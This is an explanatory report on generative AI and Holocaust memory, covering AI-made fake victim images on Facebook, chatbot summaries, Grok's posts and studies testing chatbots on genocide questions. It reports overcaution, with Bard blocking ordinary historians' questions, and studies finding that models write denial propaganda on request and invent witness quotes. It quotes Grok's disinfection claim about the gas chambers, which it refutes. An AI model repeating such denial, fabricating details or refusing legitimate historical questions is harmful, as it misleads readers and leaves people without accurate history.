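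A creator who works in the same Facebook groups says he makes no Holocaust images, and he did not know what the word "Holocaust" meant when the BBC first asked him. He estimated that a view from a Western country was worth eight times as much as one from Asia. He also estimated that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month with the right material. History reliably draws Western viewers. In one instructional video, a creator asked a chatbot for historical events to post about, and its list included the Holocaust.

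Facebook's ranking suits people who make these images for money, because it favours posts that get likes, shares and comments. A picture of a starving child invites all three, including comments such as "never forget". Some of the images drew tens of thousands of likes and shares. Nobody has measured how many of their views came from recommendations.

Meta told the BBC that the fake images did not violate its content policies, but it removed several pages and groups for impersonation or trading in pages. 90's History, for example, had once posed as the Tennessee fire marshal's office. A creator who did neither could therefore have kept posting images of invented victims.

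AI-made Holocaust images were still appearing on Facebook a year later. For *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (2026), a study for the Neuengamme concentration camp memorial in Hamburg, Benjamin Possin collected 50 AI-made images and 50 videos that 60 Facebook accounts had posted between June and August 2026. Meta had labelled 52 per cent of the images as AI-made but only 16 per cent of the videos. About 40 per cent of the posts carried no warning, even counting watermarks and prominent comments from other users.

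Few people saw any one of these posts. The median post had 115 likes and the most popular had 2,307. Possin concludes that the problem is the number of posts, and notes that a new account's feed filled with AI-made content after a short search. Possin began with searches for Neuengamme and limited the number of posts from the busiest accounts, so the sample was not random and does not show that such posts have become less popular since 2025.

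### How a sympathetic fake can help deniers

Most of these posts mourn the victims, and none of the reports describes them as denial. They can still help deniers, most directly by making genuine photographs easier to dismiss. Pawel Sawicki, the Auschwitz Museum's spokesman, told the BBC that people had begun to claim, in comments on the museum's own posts, that the photographs were AI-generated. Governments already exploit the same doubt in current conflicts. The Social Science Research Council's *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* summarises an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which found that parties to conflicts pass real atrocities off as fabrications. The analysis uses Iran as its main example.

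An invented victim also gives deniers a falsehood they can prove. Anyone can search the database of victims' names at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers, searched it for a supposed victim called Bluma Kestenberg and found only two women with similar names, born in 1889 and 1909. A fact-checker concludes that a spammer made the story up, but a denier can present the same result as evidence that Jews did, much as deniers can use a wrongly labelled photograph.

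These are reasons to expect harm, but Sawicki's comments are the only direct evidence of it. No experiment has tested whether people who learn that one Holocaust picture is fake doubt the others more. They might instead become more careful about where pictures come from, which would benefit museums.

The posts also distort the history, whether or not anyone doubts it. In Possin's sample, 33 per cent showed solidarity among prisoners and 28 per cent showed grateful prisoners with their liberators, while only 11 per cent showed anyone dead or badly injured. Possin argues that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down. Most people sent to a killing centre died within hours, but the posts, like a search engine's choice of genuine pictures, can give a false impression of what usually happened.

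Memorials and archives have asked platforms to act before anyone complains. In an early 2026 open letter published by the Arolsen Archives, they called for better detection, developed with historians, but did not object to AI in historical education as such. On 9 August 2026 the Auschwitz Museum asked platforms to restrict Holocaust stories illustrated with AI-made images, according to AAP FactCheck's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*.

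### One answer in place of ten links

In a 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Germans, 18.6 per cent of the Americans and 12.7 per cent of the Germans said they had used chatbots to get information about the Holocaust, according to Makhortykh's *The Mnemonic Paradox*. Other people see AI-written answers without choosing to, because Google now puts a summary called an AI Overview above many of its search results.

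A list of search results shows readers some of the sources the engine selected. When Google put Stormfront's page first in 2016, Wikipedia and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum still appeared just below it. Readers could see that the sources disagreed, and the site names gave them a clue about which to trust. A chatbot combines what it has learned from many sources into a single answer with a confident tone throughout. If a sentence came from a denier's page, the wording may not reveal that. The answer may include links, but readers who are satisfied with it have little reason to open them.

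Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2026), in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory*, report that visits to the USHMM's online encyclopedia from ChatGPT rose dramatically in the first nine months of 2025. The museum cannot tell how many other people read a summary of its work without visiting the site. Starting around 2000, it fought denial in search results by publishing pages that answered deniers' questions and working with Google to make those pages more visible. It is unclear how well this method works for chatbots, which don't give users a ranked list of pages.

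The Swiss audit found that people who searched Google for exaggerated Holocaust victim numbers mostly got accurate pages that did not address the claim. A chatbot has the advantage of being able to address it directly, even if no museum has published a page with those words in its title. Whether this makes readers better informed depends on how often the chatbot's answer is right.

The available figures for AI Overviews come from general knowledge questions. Oumi, an AI company, found that about nine in ten overviews were accurate, but about half contained unsupported facts. According to The Decoder, Google objected that the test questions included errors and did not resemble real searches. The questions were also unusually hard, and Oumi used an AI model to check the answers. The result is a reason to test AI Overviews on genocide, but it does not give an error rate for that subject.

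### Grok's statements about the Holocaust

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public posts on X. In mid-May 2025 it told a user that mainstream sources put the number of murdered Jews at about six million, but that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence". It condemned the genocide in the same reply.

The reply was wrong to suggest that primary evidence was missing, because the killers recorded many of the deaths themselves. In January 1943, for example, British codebreakers intercepted a telegram in which an SS officer reported that 434,508 people had arrived at Bełżec by the end of 1942. Historians still use that number for the camp's Jewish victims.

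xAI had just announced that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The company was explaining a different fault, in which Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. It was Grok that connected the change to the Holocaust reply, which it called a programming error. The timing makes this plausible, but a chatbot's account of its own mistake is just more generated text, and only xAI's records could confirm it. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

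In November, a user asked Grok to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi, according to The Jewish Chronicle (2025). Grok replied in French that the plans of the Auschwitz crematoria showed rooms designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus, with ventilation suited to that purpose "rather than for mass executions". Two days later the post was still online and had been viewed a million times, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*.

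Staff at Auschwitz used Zyklon B to murder people in the gas chambers. The camp also had typhus, and staff used the same poison to kill lice in clothing, but in other rooms. The ventilation in the largest crematoria cleared the gas so that prisoners could go in and remove the bodies. The claim that the gas chambers were for disinfection is old, and David Irving relied on a version of it in the libel case he lost.

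Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. The Paris prosecutor's office added the post to its cybercrime division's existing investigation of X and said that investigators would analyse how the AI works, according to the European Jewish Congress' *French authorities probing Grok AI over “Holocaust-denying comments”*. Their analysis could reveal more than an outside audit, because they may be able to obtain the instructions and other material that Grok received before it replied.

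According to DW, Grok later posted that its claim was wrong and had been deleted, and cited evidence that the gas chambers killed more than a million people. The correction did not explain what caused the error. French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026 and summoned employees as witnesses for late April. Musk did not attend an interview, and the investigation was still open at that point.

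### What tests of chatbots have found

A few months before Grok's first statement, Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues had put the claim about Zyklon B to five other models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the versions available in November 2024. For their paper *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (2025), they wrote nine questions on each of four genocides, basing most of the questions on deniers' arguments. They asked each question in English and in one other language, and required a yes-or-no answer with a justification.

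| Genocide | Second language | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | Ukrainian | 90 | 2 (2%) |
| Holocaust | German | 90 | 5 (6%) |
| Rwanda | French | 90 | 10 (11%) |
| Cambodia | Khmer | 100 | 20 (20%) |

All ten answers to the question about Zyklon B were correct, as were all the answers on whether Jews invented the Holocaust for profit and whether Zionists helped to organise it. Two of the five errors were in German answers that quibbled over the word "genocide" or the dates in the question. The more serious errors included Gemini's claim that the accepted figure of about 80,000 deaths at the Majdanek camp was too high, and Llama's false claim that the Red Cross had reported only 300,000 deaths in the camps.

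Language affected accuracy most on questions about Cambodia. The models got 18 of 55 answers wrong in Khmer but only 2 of 45 in English. Some of the Khmer answers blamed the Vietnamese for the killings or described the Khmer Rouge, the regime responsible, as patriots. Mixtral could barely use Khmer and once answered a question about the genocide with the words "Angkor Wat".

The answer key may explain some of the errors. It lists "no" as the correct answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, although Ulloa and colleagues note that a tribunal found that they did. Most of the errors on Rwanda came from a trick question about whether a court had convicted the army officer Théoneste Bagosora of conspiracy to commit genocide. The court convicted him of genocide but not of conspiracy. When the researchers repeated the test in March 2025, 96 per cent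 of the yes-or-no answers were the same.

People also ask chatbots to write things, which creates more chances for error. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five small or mid-sized models on 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions. Each model was asked for eleven kinds of text about each event, such as a textbook passage, a museum label or a social media post. Three other AI models then judged whether each text was closer to the factual account or to a documented false one. The table shows the share of texts that a majority of the judges did not consider closer to the factual account.

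| Model | Neutral request | Request for the false version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Grok-3-mini did best on neutral requests, although the same company's chatbot cast doubt on the gas chambers. The Grok account on X has its own instructions and replies under other people's posts, so testing the model alone can miss what users see there.

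The models rarely produced outright falsehoods. Judges gave the worst score to 0.8 to 4.2 per cent of the failed texts, or roughly one in 1,000 of all GPT-4.1-mini's texts and one in 75 of Mistral's. More often, the models softened or left out the worst facts, or presented both versions as equally valid. Failure rates were among the highest for social media posts and museum labels, and among the lowest for textbook passages and fact-checks.

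The exact failure rates are less certain than the overall pattern. No historians took part, and the human check covered only 30 texts, on which the AI judges agreed with most of the human raters 86 per cent of the time. Some prompts were vague. One asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957 without naming the Kyshtym nuclear disaster, and the model invented a burst dam. The high rates in the last column show that the models will write propaganda on request, which affects how much denial people can publish, but they do not show that a student who asks an honest question will receive propaganda.

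### When chatbots refuse to answer

A model could avoid many errors by declining to answer, but it would then withhold accurate history too. There is less evidence on such refusals, and most of it is older. In September 2023, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, in English, Ukrainian and Russian (*High-Risk Memories?*, 2026). Bard's safeguards blocked some answers, apparently most often in Russian. These were questions a historian might ask, such as how many people died in a massacre and who was responsible. More recently, Yandex's Alice refused to answer in English about the Bucha massacre.

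The errors in the answers that the 2023 chatbots did give show why a developer might prefer a chatbot to refuse. At best, about half of the answers fully matched the historians' account. More than half of Bard's contained invented details, including quotations from witnesses who never existed. Much better models have since replaced all three products, so these error rates are out of date, but developers still have to choose whether a chatbot should refuse or guess.

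Makhortykh and colleagues recommend that chatbots decline questions they lack the information to answer properly. That would be sensible for a little-known massacre, where an invented witness could pass unnoticed, but not for the gas chambers, where the evidence is plentiful and a refusal would leave a denier's claim unanswered. A filter that reacts to words such as "Auschwitz" cannot tell these cases apart, for the same reason that moderation software deletes museums' posts.

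### Routine errors and scandals

In "Routine Distortion" (Digital Hate Review, September 2026), Mykola Makhortykh and Elizaveta Kuznetsova argue that researchers pay too much attention to viral fakes and too little to errors in everyday use of generative AI, according to the journal's summary. They use "routine distortion" to mean unrequested misrepresentation that arises from how the technology works, such as its tendency to invent details. Many such errors fall outside IHRA's definition of distortion, but Makhortykh and Kuznetsova worry that they can still mischaracterise the genocide and weaken trust in real evidence.

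False chatbot answers in private conversations could reach as many people as Grok's public post, which had a million views. If the 2025 survey represents American adults, about 50 million of them have used a chatbot to learn about the Holocaust. If each asked one question and 3 per cent of the answers contained a false statement, 1.5 million people would have received one. The Auschwitz Museum could find Grok's post and object because it was public, but only the user sees a wrong answer in a private conversation, so nobody else can correct it.

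The comparison gives all errors equal weight, though some do more harm than others. In 2023 ChatGPT said that 30,000 to 60,000 Jews were killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941, when the established figure is about 33,000. That mistake does far less damage than a claim that the gas chambers were for disinfection. Scandals also have consequences that routine errors seldom do, including a criminal investigation in which authorities can demand a company's records.

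The argument is stronger for omissions, because readers can't notice them unless they already know the history. Lee and colleagues describe chatbot accounts of the Holocaust that are often accurate but use sanitised language and end with hopeful lessons. This fits the softened texts that Ortu and colleagues found and the grateful prisoners in Possin's sample. To measure such omissions, researchers would have to ask chatbots the same ordinary questions in several languages and have historians list what each answer left out.
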